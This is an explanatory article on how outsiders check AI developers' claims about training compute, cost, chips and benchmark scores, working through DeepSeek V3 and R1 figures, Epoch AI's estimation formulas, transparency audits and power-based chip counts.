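# How claims about AI training cost and capability are checked

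## What developers claim and what checking a claim involves

Companies that develop AI models publish claims about how much computing the training took, what it cost, which chips they used and how well the model performs. Investors, customers and governments act on these claims, but the companies keep most of the evidence private. Outsiders can check the claims only by doing arithmetic, repeating tests and using whatever access the developer allows.

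In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a language model called V3 and said it had cost under $6 million to train. Investors reacted a month later, just after the company released a second model, R1. On 27 January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion, almost 17% of its market value. Semafor's *US tech stocks tumble following launch of China’s DeepSeek* (2025) describes this as the largest one-day loss of any company in history. The shares rose 8.8% the next day, and Hoskins and Edwards reported in *US tech stocks steady after DeepSeek AI app shock* that experts thought the selloff might have been an over-reaction.

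Anyone deciding whether to sell that Monday faced three separate questions: whether the number was true, whether it meant what readers thought it meant, and whether an outsider could have found out.

News reports soon misread the second figure, DeepSeek's training cost of $6 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024) had stated that this covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, nevertheless treated it as the cost of developing the model and compared it with the reported cost of developing OpenAI's o1, of which it was 3% to 5%. The technology news site TechSpot attached the figure to the wrong model, R1. It then presented as the "true costs" an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had invested about $1.6 billion in servers, which were also used for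 a hedge fund's trading. In The Nightly's *DeepSeek*, an account of the crash, analysts at Bernstein wondered whether the $6 million left out prior research, though DeepSeek had said so a month earlier in the same paragraph as the figure.

Specialists also make mistakes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, that nobody had reported V3's pre-training cost, although a table near the front of DeepSeek's report gives it. None of these confusions shows whether the number was accurate.

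### The basic terms

A language model consists mostly of parameters, adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training feeds the model text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The amount of computing depends on the active parameters, so using the total in a formula for training compute gives an answer about eighteen times too high.

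Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from text. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and reasoning through fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Pre-training has traditionally used most of the computing. But Bengio and colleagues found that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing while the model is in use. A figure for pre-training alone may therefore leave out more than it once did.

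The unit for counting computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that went into a model. Developers often give GPU-hours instead. A GPU is the kind of chip on which most AI training runs, and a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour, so 2,048 chips running for a day make 49,152 GPU-hours. Chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. Utilisation is the share of their theoretical peak speed that goes into the model's own calculations. Two short formulas tie these quantities together:

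- training compute = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak speed in FLOP per second × utilisation
- final-run cost = GPU-hours × price of a GPU-hour

Final-run cost is the price of the chip time for the one training run that produced the released model. It excludes experiments, staff and equipment. DeepSeek's figure is a final-run cost that assumes chips rent for $2 an hour each, so DeepSeek is mainly claiming how many chip-hours the run took.

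A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. MMLU, for years the most familiar, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects. A harness is the software that puts the questions to a model, collects its answers and grades them. Its settings can change a model's score. Chan pointed out in a July 2024 essay, *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU when prompted to reason step by step, and 87.2% under the method OpenAI used for the rival models in the same comparison. Both scores were self-reported, meaning that the developer obtained them. An independent score is one that somebody else obtained on the same benchmark.

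How easily outsiders can check a capability claim depends on how the developer releases the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it. Other models stay on the developer's computers, and outsiders can use them only through an app or a paid API.

### Five kinds of claim

Claims about compute used are the most technical and among the rarest. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP for its model in 2024. DeepSeek's claim about money spent moved Nvidia's shares. DeepSeek also made a claim about hardware, saying it used 2,048 H800s, which are Nvidia chips with reduced capability. Other claims are benchmark scores, such as GPT-4o's 88.7%. Developers also claim feats, such as solving an open problem in mathematics or reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI did in July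 2025 by solving five of six problems.

Claims about the compute, money and hardware used in training concern past events, and the remaining evidence is logs, invoices and machines that the developer controls. A benchmark score describes something the model should still be able to do, so anyone with access to the model can test it again. A claimed feat, such as a mathematical proof, requires both kinds of checking. Mathematicians can check the proof without knowing where it came from, but checking whether the model found it without help requires evidence of what happened at the time.

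"Compute" can also refer to different quantities. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which is part of a yearly series that scores AI companies on what they disclose, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) ask separately for the compute used in the final training run and for the compute used when research and development is included. A company can report one figure honestly, and readers may still mistake it for the other.

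A claim is extraordinary, and needs more evidence, when it departs far from what earlier models of that cost or date would lead one to expect. Bengio and colleagues say that pre-training a leading system occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and they put the cost of acquiring the resources to develop one from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. That is more than thirty times the cost claimed for V3, but it includes data and specialist labour and dates from a year later, when models had grown. A closer comparison is the tens of millions of dollars that TechSpot gave for training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model by the American company Anthropic that DeepSeek named as V3's equal. The gap is then somewhere between four-fold and sixteen-fold, which is still surprising, but much less so. Most of the reduction comes from choosing a baseline that measures the same thing.

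How far a claimed result is from the baseline affects which explanation is likely. If a new model beats last month's by a point, the developer probably just trained a slightly better model. If it beats every rival at a twentieth of the price, mismatched definitions, a fault in the test harness, and contamination (test questions or answers in the training data) all become serious possibilities, and a reader should want them ruled out. Baselines also change over time. An Olympiad gold-medal score was extraordinary in July 2025, when models first reached it, but no longer is.

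### Kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

The weakest evidence is a number that the developer publishes with nothing to support it. It shows what the company is willing to say in public and gives others a specific claim to test later. AI21's FLOP figure, taken alone, is an example.

A consistency check tests whether the disclosed figures agree with one another and with known physics and prices. If the parameters, tokens and GPU-hours in a report together imply that the chips ran faster than their peak speed, an outsider can tell that at least one of the figures is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the figures are true, because a developer who knows the same formulas could have chosen them to fit. The check also cannot reveal a second training run that the developer didn't mention.

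Rerunning a released model provides evidence from outside the developer and can establish what the model does under stated conditions. This evidence is especially strong for an open-weight model, since the tester holds a fixed copy. A model behind a paid connection can change between the announcement and the test; Chan complained of OpenAI's "stealth" updates. The tester also needs the original prompts and settings to reproduce a particular score, which is why Wan and colleagues now count an evaluation as externally reproducible only if the company has released both its code and its prompts. A matching score does not rule out contamination, because a model that has memorised the answers will give them to every tester. It also provides almost no information about what the training cost.

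Reproduction means repeating the training or the experiment independently. If another team follows the published method and gets a comparable model for comparable compute, the method works and the claimed efficiency is possible. This is strong evidence, but it is expensive to get, and it doesn't show that the original developer used the method, chips and budget it reported. A failed reproduction is harder to interpret, because the second team may have lacked details or data that the first team didn't share.

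The strongest evidence is direct observation by an outsider with access to the developer's records, machines or staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes audits of this type, in which third parties verify companies' safety and security claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information". The same access could settle questions of cost and hardware that no other evidence can, including which training runs took place, on which chips and for how long. However, inspectors see only what the company shows them during their visit, and everyone else has to trust the inspectors because their evidence usually stays confidential.

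This order suits claims about how a developer made a model. For a benchmark score, an independent rerun of the benchmark on an open-weight model may well be stronger evidence than a visit to the developer's office. For a theorem, a checked proof is stronger evidence than either.

Even strong evidence of this kind doesn't settle what a number means. *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, recommends asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim. In its example, scores on olympiad questions can be genuine but still not support a claim about a broader ability that also requires common sense and adaptability.

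### How much outsiders can check at present

*From Claim to Check*, a paper by Chaudhury presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), assesses whether an outsider could validate developers' claims using only the information released alongside them. It covers 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers. Chaudhury judged the claims against a six-field rubric and found that only 21% were directly verifiable.

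Three faults caused most of the failures. The wording was often ambiguous, so a checker could not tell what result would count against the claim. Chan quotes, for example, Anthropic's 2024 announcement that Claude 3 Opus had "near-human levels of comprehension". Other claims came with an incomplete protocol, the description of how the developer ran the test. For others, outsiders had no access to the relevant evaluation context, so they could not have repeated the test even with a full description.

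The audit is small, and Chaudhury calls it a proof of concept. About 13 of the 61 claims (21%) passed, so judging three claims differently would change the pass rate by about five percentage points. A stricter or looser rubric would change it more.

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, a larger audit from the same conference, used a less strict standard. It graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale, taking them from 68 model cards (the descriptions that developers publish with their models) and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project. Even by this standard, only 38.1% of the claims were well supported, while 20.1% were unsubstantiated and about two fifths fell in between. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported. The two audits' percentages are not interchangeable, because a claim may have decent support on paper and still be impossible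 for an outsider to test.

Developers publish even less information about compute and cost. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure items and found an average of 40.69, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall reflects a harder test, with 55 new items, and a different set of companies. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for information about the resources behind their models. AI21 Labs published its FLOP count in 2024 but not in 2025. Even a perfect score on the index would not guarantee that the disclosed information was correct.

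A claim that can't be verified may still be true. Chan, who is thoroughly sceptical of press releases, thought outright fraud was rare and specific statements about benchmark scores were "almost always correct", but he found the headline comparisons built on those scores misleading. This is one researcher's judgement from 2024, and he gave no count, but it fits the DeepSeek episode, where readers misunderstood a figure whose limits the company had printed beside it. Chaudhury's 21% are claims that an outsider could test, which doesn't mean they would all pass.

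## Checking training compute and cost by arithmetic

DeepSeek published enough detail about V3 for anyone to test its compute claim with a calculator. The test compares two estimates. An operation count uses the model and its training data to estimate how much arithmetic the training required. A hardware count uses the chips and the training time to estimate how much arithmetic the chips could have done. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models and their compute, explains how to make both estimates.

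### Counting operations

To predict the next token, a language model multiplies numbers by its parameters and adds up the products. Each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition for every token, so this forward pass costs about 2 FLOP per active parameter. The training software then has to work out how to reduce the model's error. In the backward pass it calculates how the error depends on each parameter, and also how it depends on the inputs to each layer of the model, which it needs in order to continue to the layer before. Each of these calculations takes roughly as much arithmetic as the forward pass, which adds another 4 FLOP. The total is 6 FLOP per active parameter per token:

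- training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

If the model goes through the same text twice, its tokens count twice.

The formula is approximate because it leaves out the extra arithmetic needed for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it. This arithmetic grows with the length of the text. Nvidia counts 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one stretch of text. The formula gives 1.99 × 10¹⁶ for a stretch of 8,192 tokens, about 8% less. This difference hardly matters when disputed claims differ by a factor of ten.

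### Counting chip time

The hardware count is the formula for GPU-hours from the previous section, written out in full:

- training compute = chips × seconds of training × peak speed × utilisation

Manufacturers publish each chip's peak speed, and some developers publish the number of chips and the training time. Utilisation is harder to find, and it usually falls as the cluster grows. Epoch AI collected figures ranging from 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA, and considered more than 75% very unlikely even on a single chip. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the current documentation for its database, puts the typical range for large training runs at 30–50%. Outsiders usually have to guess the utilisation, so Epoch prefers the operation count when it has the inputs for both methods.

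The two estimates share no inputs, since one uses parameters and tokens and the other uses chips, hours and peak speed. If a developer discloses all of these, an outsider can solve for utilisation, the only remaining unknown. A result above 100% is impossible, and one of 80% across thousands of chips would be hard to believe. A result in the usual range means the disclosed model, data and hardware could belong to the same training run.

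### DeepSeek-V3 worked through

V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The operation count is:

- 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek also stated that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours:

- 14.8 × 180,000 ≈ 2.66 million GPU-hours ≈ 9.6 billion chip-seconds

Dividing the FLOP by the chip-seconds gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each chip. Epoch AI did this calculation in January 2025, when many people suspected DeepSeek of understating its costs. Epoch AI assumed a peak speed of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which gives a utilisation of 23%. On 2,048 chips, 2.66 million GPU-hours take 54 days, which is consistent with DeepSeek's statement that pre-training lasted less than two months.

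The percentage depends on which peak speed is used. Chips work faster when each number uses fewer bits, and Nvidia lists a peak for its H100 chip of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in an 8-bit format and 0.989 × 10¹⁵ in a 16-bit one. DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same computing speed but slower connections between chips. DeepSeek mixed 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, so neither peak is exactly right. Epoch AI took its lower 8-bit figure from the version of the H800 that plugs into a standard expansion slot (PCIe), although its own guide recommends using the faster version's figure for models trained on a cluster.

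| Peak speed assumed | FLOP per second | Utilisation of V3's chips |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, faster version | 1.979 × 10¹⁵ | 17% |
| 8-bit, PCIe version | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 23% |
| 16-bit, faster version | 0.989 × 10¹⁵ | 35% |

All three results are physically possible, and both 8-bit results are below the typical range. That counts against the suspicion that DeepSeek hid GPU-hours. An estimate based only on the size of the model and its data, assuming 30–50% utilisation at Epoch's peak, would have been between 1.2 and 2.0 million GPU-hours, which is less than DeepSeek reported. Epoch AI concluded that the real mystery was why the run had been so expensive.

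Network traffic is a likely answer. V3 divides most of its parameters into groups called experts and sends each token to a few of them, which mostly sit on different chips. In Epoch AI's rough calculation, each token is sent as 7,168 two-byte numbers to eight experts in each of 58 layers, which comes to about 10²⁰ bytes over 14.8 trillion tokens. If all of it crossed the slower network between servers, delivery alone would take more than 11 days. Collecting the results and repeating the traffic for the backward pass would multiply that several times, possibly to more than the 55 days of the whole run. DeepSeek said it avoided this by sending data while the chips were calculating. It also steered tokens towards experts close together. The reported time is therefore feasible only if this engineering worked.

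Outsiders can confirm the parameter count because V3 is an open-weight model. Its public configuration file lists 58 layers with 256 experts each and gives each expert's dimensions. Epoch AI multiplied these together and got 653 billion parameters, nearly all of the 671 billion that DeepSeek reported. The eight experts chosen for each token account for about 20 billion of the 37 billion active parameters, and the rest are in parts of the model that every token passes through. The formula uses only the active parameters, so putting in all 671 billion would wrongly imply that each chip ran at four times its peak speed and make DeepSeek's claim look false.

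The arithmetic sets a minimum for the chip time but no maximum. At Epoch's figure for peak speed, no cluster of H800s could have done this training in less than about 610,000 GPU-hours, so a claim of half a million would have been false. But a run of 5 million GPU-hours would have been physically possible, at a utilisation of 12%. The check therefore can't rule out the accusation against DeepSeek, which was that the true number was higher than the one it reported.

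### Calibrating the method on Llama 3.1

Llama 3.1 405B is a useful comparison because Meta disclosed its utilisation too. All 405 billion parameters are active for every token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model, gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By the formula, that budget corresponds to 15.6 trillion tokens, which is the number Meta reported. The match proves little because Meta probably used the same formula to calculate its budget.

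The GPU-hours provide a better test. Meta's description of the models, reproduced in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, lists 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours for the 405B model. Dividing as before gives 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each chip, or 35% of the 16-bit peak. Meta reported between 38% and 43%. Part of the gap comes from the attention arithmetic that the factor of 6 leaves out. Adding it at the rate implied by Nvidia's count raises the estimate to just under 38%. The GPU-hours may also include interruptions and later training stages that Meta's utilisation figure does not cover. An outsider who knew the utilisation but not the GPU-hours would have predicted 25 to 28 million GPU-hours, 10–20% too few.

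Llama's chips and V3's chips did useful arithmetic at almost exactly the same speed, 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours with Llama's 30.84 million, notes that Llama performed no better, and mentions that some people doubted DeepSeek's numbers. Llama used about eleven times as many GPU-hours, but it also has about eleven times as many active parameters, so DeepSeek's claim doesn't require unusually fast chips. If DeepSeek hid a large number of GPU-hours, either its chips ran much more slowly than Meta's or it trained on many more tokens than it reported. Slower chips are conceivable because the connections between H800s are weaker, but the disclosed figures give no evidence of them.

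Some of the doubt came from a comparison with Llama 3 70B, a smaller Meta model that took around twice as much compute as V3 and did significantly worse on benchmarks. This made 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP seem too little for a model as good as V3. Epoch AI attributed the difference to better model design, and possibly better data. Comparing GPU-hours with FLOP cannot test that explanation.

### From GPU-hours to dollars

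DeepSeek reported using 2,664,000 GPU-hours to pre-train V3, 119,000 to extend the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training. The total is 2.788 million GPU-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at $2 an hour. The multiplication is correct, but DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster, so the figure is what the run would have cost someone renting the chips at that rate. At $3 an hour, the same run would have cost $8.4 million.

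DeepSeek said that the total excludes "ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data", among other work. In an ablation experiment, researchers train a model with one component removed or changed to see whether that component helps. A company may run many of these before settling on a design.

An owner of chips can calculate the cost of a run differently. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated the amortised cost, which is the value that the hardware loses during the run, plus electricity. They assumed that chips lose value as better ones appear, by about 28% in a year. The calculation for hardware is:

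- amortised hardware cost ≈ value of one chip at the start × chip-years of training × 0.32

The 0.32 is their yearly rate at which chips lose value at the start of a run, and they assume the loss is linear for simplicity. A chip's value includes its share of the server and the network. V3's GPU-hours equal 318 chip-years, so the run used up the value of about 103 chips, or 5% of the 2,048-chip cluster.

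Converting this to dollars requires a price per chip. *DeepSeek Debates*, the SemiAnalysis article by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) that gave the $1.6 billion figure for servers, estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. Dividing the server cost by the number of chips gives roughly $32,000 per chip, although the mix includes cheaper models. At that price, V3's amortised hardware cost was about $3.3 million, and buying the whole cluster would have cost about $66 million. The proportions are similar to those found by Cottier and colleagues, whose estimates from rental prices were on average about twice as high as their amortised ones. For OpenAI's GPT-4, they estimated an amortised cost of $40 million on hardware that cost $800 million to acquire.

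None of these figures includes research. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run, counting experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. They also found that research staff, including their shares in the company, made up 29–49% of the total cost of four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra). Applying both ranges to V3's $5.576 million gives a development cost of roughly $9 million to $44 million. This estimate is crude because it assumes that a Chinese company spends the way American ones do. It may well be too low, because DeepSeek made its final run cheap by first designing an efficient model. Patel and colleagues wrote that one of V3's main innovations, a more compact form of attention, took a team several months to develop.

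The various costs are answers to different questions:

| Question | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| How much value did the hardware lose during V3's training? | $3.3 million |
| What would the training have cost at $2 per GPU-hour? | $5.6 million |
| What might V3 have cost to develop, with experiments and staff? | $9–44 million |
| What would the 2,048-chip cluster have cost to buy? | $66 million |
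| How much had DeepSeek spent on servers altogether? | $1.6 billion |

The $1.6 billion in the last row does not contradict the $5.6 million, because it is for servers that DeepSeek shares with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and training is only one of the servers' uses. A fleet of 50,000 chips could supply all of V3's GPU-hours in 56 hours. Patel and colleagues put the cost of operating the fleet at another $944 million. Their estimates come from their firm's own analysis of the chip market, and nothing in DeepSeek's training report confirms or refutes them.

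Patel and colleagues called the $6 million figure wrong and said it was like quoting the price of one part as the price of the whole product. This is a fair objection to the headlines, but not to DeepSeek's report. They also objected that the figure left out the cost of owning the hardware. In principle, a rental price covers that cost, because the owner has to recover the purchase price and the electricity bill from the rent.

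### Testing the method on R1

Outsiders were able to compare an estimate for R1 with a later disclosure. When DeepSeek released the model in January 2025, it did not say how much compute the training had taken. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek deliberately left this out because the number would show that the company had more chips than people believed. Epoch AI tried to calculate the number from the information in the paper.

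DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to the base version of V3. The model wrote several answers to each question, the training software scored them, mostly by checking whether they were correct, and the training then made high-scoring answers more likely. Epoch estimated the compute for the main stage with this formula:

- compute ≈ steps × questions per step × answers per question × tokens per answer × active parameters × 8

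The factor is 8 because writing a token took about 4 FLOP per active parameter and the backward pass added the usual 4. Writing a token took twice the usual amount because V3's form of attention needs more compute. Epoch took the number of steps (about 8,000) and the average length of an answer (about 4,000 tokens) from the charts in DeepSeek's paper. The paper did not give the batch size (the number of questions and answers per step), so Epoch used 1,024 questions and 64 answers, the figures from an earlier DeepSeek project. The result was 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or about $1 million if the chips were used as efficiently as in pre-training.

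Epoch called the batch size its biggest source of uncertainty and said that 512 questions per step would halve the estimate. DeepSeek also ran a second round of reinforcement learning, which might have doubled the cost. Weighing these possibilities, Epoch kept $1 million as its estimate of the cost of everything R1 added to V3, and thought this figure was equally likely to be too high or too low.

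DeepSeek disclosed the figure in September 2025, when the journal Nature published the R1 paper. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) gives a total of $294,000, again at $2 an hour:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, an experimental model trained only by reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
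| R1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Epoch's estimate was 3.4 times too high, which is fairly close for a calculation with two borrowed inputs. This was partly luck, because two errors offset each other. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. That makes 5.3 million answers, about a hundredth of the 524 million Epoch had assumed. If Epoch's other assumptions had been right, R1-Zero would have cost about $10,000. It cost $202,000, so each answer cost about twenty times what Epoch's estimate implied.

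Much of this second error probably came from utilisation. If the answers averaged 4,000 tokens, the chips ran at about 1% of the peak speed that Epoch assumed, or at a few per cent if the answers were much longer. Epoch had considered 5% and dismissed it as unrealistic. But a model writes an answer one token at a time, and the training can't move on until the longest answers are complete. DeepSeek generated the answers in 650 batches of 8,192, each enough for 16 steps. Over the 198 hours that DeepSeek reported, that is about 18 minutes per batch. The maximum answer length for most of the training was 32,768 tokens, which would take 11 minutes to write at the 50 tokens a second at which DeepSeek served R1 to customers. Many of the chips may have had little to do while the last answers finished.

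Epoch AI had made a second estimate, of between $600,000 and $2.2 million, from the price DeepSeek charged customers for generating text. It seemed to support the first, but both estimates wrongly assumed that R1-Zero had generated two trillion tokens, so their agreement was not evidence that either was right.

The method is therefore less reliable for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. Utilisation in pre-training is rarely far from 30–50%, so guessing it introduces little error. In R1-Zero's training it was probably more than ten times lower. As developers use more of their compute for reinforcement learning, outsiders will need to know the GPU-hours, or at least the batch size and the length of the answers.

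Like the V3 figure, the $294,000 covers less than many readers assumed, because it leaves out the base model. Adding the GPU-hours for V3's pre-training and text-length extension brings the total for R1 to 2.93 million GPU-hours, or $5.9 million, about twenty times as much. The $294,000 also excludes preparatory experiments with a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on A100s, an older Nvidia chip. *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, a Reuters story carried by CTV News, reported that R1 trained for 80 hours on 512 chips. At $2 per GPU-hour that comes to $82,000, so the reported training time covers only the last of the three stages in the table, while the headline figure covers all three.

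### When developers withhold the inputs

Few developers publish as much as DeepSeek did for V3. When Epoch AI studied what had driven the growth in training compute, it had utilisation estimates for only 22 models. MedBERT's developers said they had trained their medical language model on one chip for a week, but not which number format they had used. Epoch AI notes that the number format alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

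Epoch attaches a margin of error to each estimate in its database and aims to be right nine times out of ten:

- A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the truth. Epoch uses this label when the developer disclosed everything, or when only the utilisation is missing.
- A "likely" estimate should be within a factor of 10.
- A "speculative" estimate should be within a factor of 31. GPT-4 is in this group, because Epoch had to rely on second-hand reports about its hardware and training time.

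Even a factor of 3 can decide whether a model falls above or below a legal threshold for training compute.

If a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI can still estimate compute from benchmark scores. It takes models whose compute is public, fits a curve relating compute to scores on each benchmark, and reads off the compute that would normally produce the new model's scores. This works only if the new model is about as efficient as the models used to fit the curve. It would have overestimated the compute for V3, which did better than Llama 3 70B with half the compute. The method is therefore least reliable for checking claims of unusual efficiency.

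The newest models from the largest companies mostly fall into this last group. According to the 2025 transparency index, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had disclosed almost nothing about the resources used to build their models, so at the start of 2026 outsiders still lacked the parameter counts, token counts and GPU-hours that either formula requires. A company may also release a model's parameters without disclosing its GPU-hours. Anyone could download R1 in January 2025, but its GPU-hours weren't published for another eight months.

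### What arithmetic cannot detect

If DeepSeek had really trained V3 on 29.6 trillion tokens, using 5.3 million GPU-hours, and then halved both numbers in its report, the calculated utilisation would still be 23%. The published parameters would not reveal this, because a model's size doesn't depend on how much text it was trained on. The number and type of chips also come from the developer, and checking them takes other evidence. Consistent figures are still some evidence that a report is accurate, since a false set would have to agree with the engineering details in the report and with anything that employees or suppliers reveal later.

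The calculation cannot detect earlier training runs. DeepSeek said that V3's training was stable and never had to be resumed from an earlier version of the model. That statement covers only the official run and would be true even if the company had abandoned others beforehand. The range of 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues used for development compute is a statistical allowance for such work, based on a handful of other models, so it cannot show what happened at DeepSeek.

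The formulas also don't count the work of training another model whose output a developer uses. In V3's post-training, DeepSeek used distillation (training one model on the output of another) to transfer reasoning ability from an R1-series model. DeepSeek put the cost of the whole post-training stage at $10,000, and its cost table has no entry for training the R1-series model.

The other model may belong to a competitor. Patel and colleagues believed that some of DeepSeek's training data came from OpenAI's models. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 included many answers written by OpenAI models, but said it had not intentionally added such material in the final phase of pre-training. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Lewis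 Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, said he couldn't be completely sure R1 had not trained on OpenAI's output, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method suggested it didn't need to. The operation count can't settle the question, because training V3 on one token takes about 2.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP whether the token was written by a person or by a model that cost another company tens of millions of dollars.

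## Checking which chips were used and how many

Downloading V3 can't confirm that DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, because a model's parameters are numbers that contain no record of the chips that calculated them. To check a claim about hardware, outsiders have to examine technical details in the developer's papers, the electricity and buildings that a large cluster needs, and records of who bought and shipped the chips.

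### Technical details in papers

Engineers often explain how they worked around the limits of their chips, and those limits can show which chips they had. Memory is the most common example, because a model that doesn't fit on one chip has to be split across several. An H800 has 80 GB of memory, so if a team says its chips had less than that, the chips were not H800s.

The number format used in training can also help identify the chips. DeepSeek trains its models in FP8, an 8-bit format. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the newsletter Tech Buzz China, reports that Huawei's Ascend 910C chip does not support FP8 directly, but the newer Ascend 950 series does. Software can be even stronger evidence. Chips in a cluster exchange data through a communication library. Nvidia's is called NCCL and Huawei's is called HCCL, so a team that mentions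 HCCL was almost certainly using Huawei chips.

These details can rule out chips more reliably than they can identify them, because chips from different makers share specifications. Huawei's 910B and the K100, made by the Chinese company Hygon, both have 64 GB of memory. *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training an image generator on the K100. Developers also write these papers themselves, so a dishonest developer could leave out a revealing detail or invent a false one.

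### Electricity

Power consumption is harder to hide. Epoch AI estimates a cluster's peak demand with this formula:

- peak power = chip power × number of chips × system overhead × facility overhead

Chip power is the manufacturer's stated maximum for one chip. System overhead covers the rest of the computer equipment, such as ordinary processors, network switches and storage. Epoch sets it at 1.82, based on Nvidia's H100 server. Facility overhead covers cooling and other losses in the building, and averaged 1.14 in specialised AI data centres in the United States in 2023.

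An H100 draws up to 700 watts. If all of the roughly 50,000 chips that SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek were H100s, the fleet would need:

- 700 W × 50,000 × 1.82 × 1.14 ≈ 73 million watts, or 73 megawatts (MW)

Outsiders usually start from a site's power supply and solve the formula for the number of chips. The answer depends heavily on the type of chip. A 73 MW site could power 50,000 H100s but only 25,000 chips that draw 1,400 watts each. Facility overhead matters less. Using the average for all American data centres, which was 1.43, would reduce the H100 estimate from 50,000 to about 40,000.

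When Epoch knows a site's power but not its chips, it sometimes estimates the computing speed directly from the efficiency of the chips the site most likely uses. For systems several years in the future, it assumes that speed per watt improves by a factor of 1.26 each year. At that rate, misjudging the chip generation by two years would make the speed estimate wrong by about 60%.

Power draw is also weak evidence of who made the chips. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Huawei chips would draw about 23 MW, and Epoch's formula gives the same figure for 16,000 H100s.

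### Buildings, accounts and shipments

Analysts use satellite images and building permits mainly to estimate a site's power. Images can show rooftop cooling units and an adjacent substation, and a series of images shows when construction finished. Permits may list floor area and backup generators. An analyst estimates how much heat the cooling units can remove, which is close to the amount of power the computers can use, and then applies the formula. The result is closer to a maximum than to a count, because operators install spare cooling and a finished hall may stand half empty for months. Neither the images nor the permits identify the chips inside or the company using them.

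Company accounts give spending, which an analyst can convert into chips. Epoch estimates the cost of a cluster's hardware like this:

- hardware cost = chip price × number of chips × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85

The first factor adds the cost of the rest of the server, the second adds the cost of the network between servers, and the third is a discount for large buyers. Their product is 1.71. At an assumed price of $25,000 per chip, a company that spent $1 billion on AI hardware would have about 23,000 chips, or about 20,000 if it got no discount. It is harder to establish how much a company spent on AI hardware, because accounts often combine AI servers with buildings and other equipment, and private companies may not publish accounts.

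Customs records list goods by category, value and country. Analysts can use them to estimate how many chips entered a country, but they usually can't tell which developer ended up with the chips, and they can't trace goods that a dealer resells through a third country.

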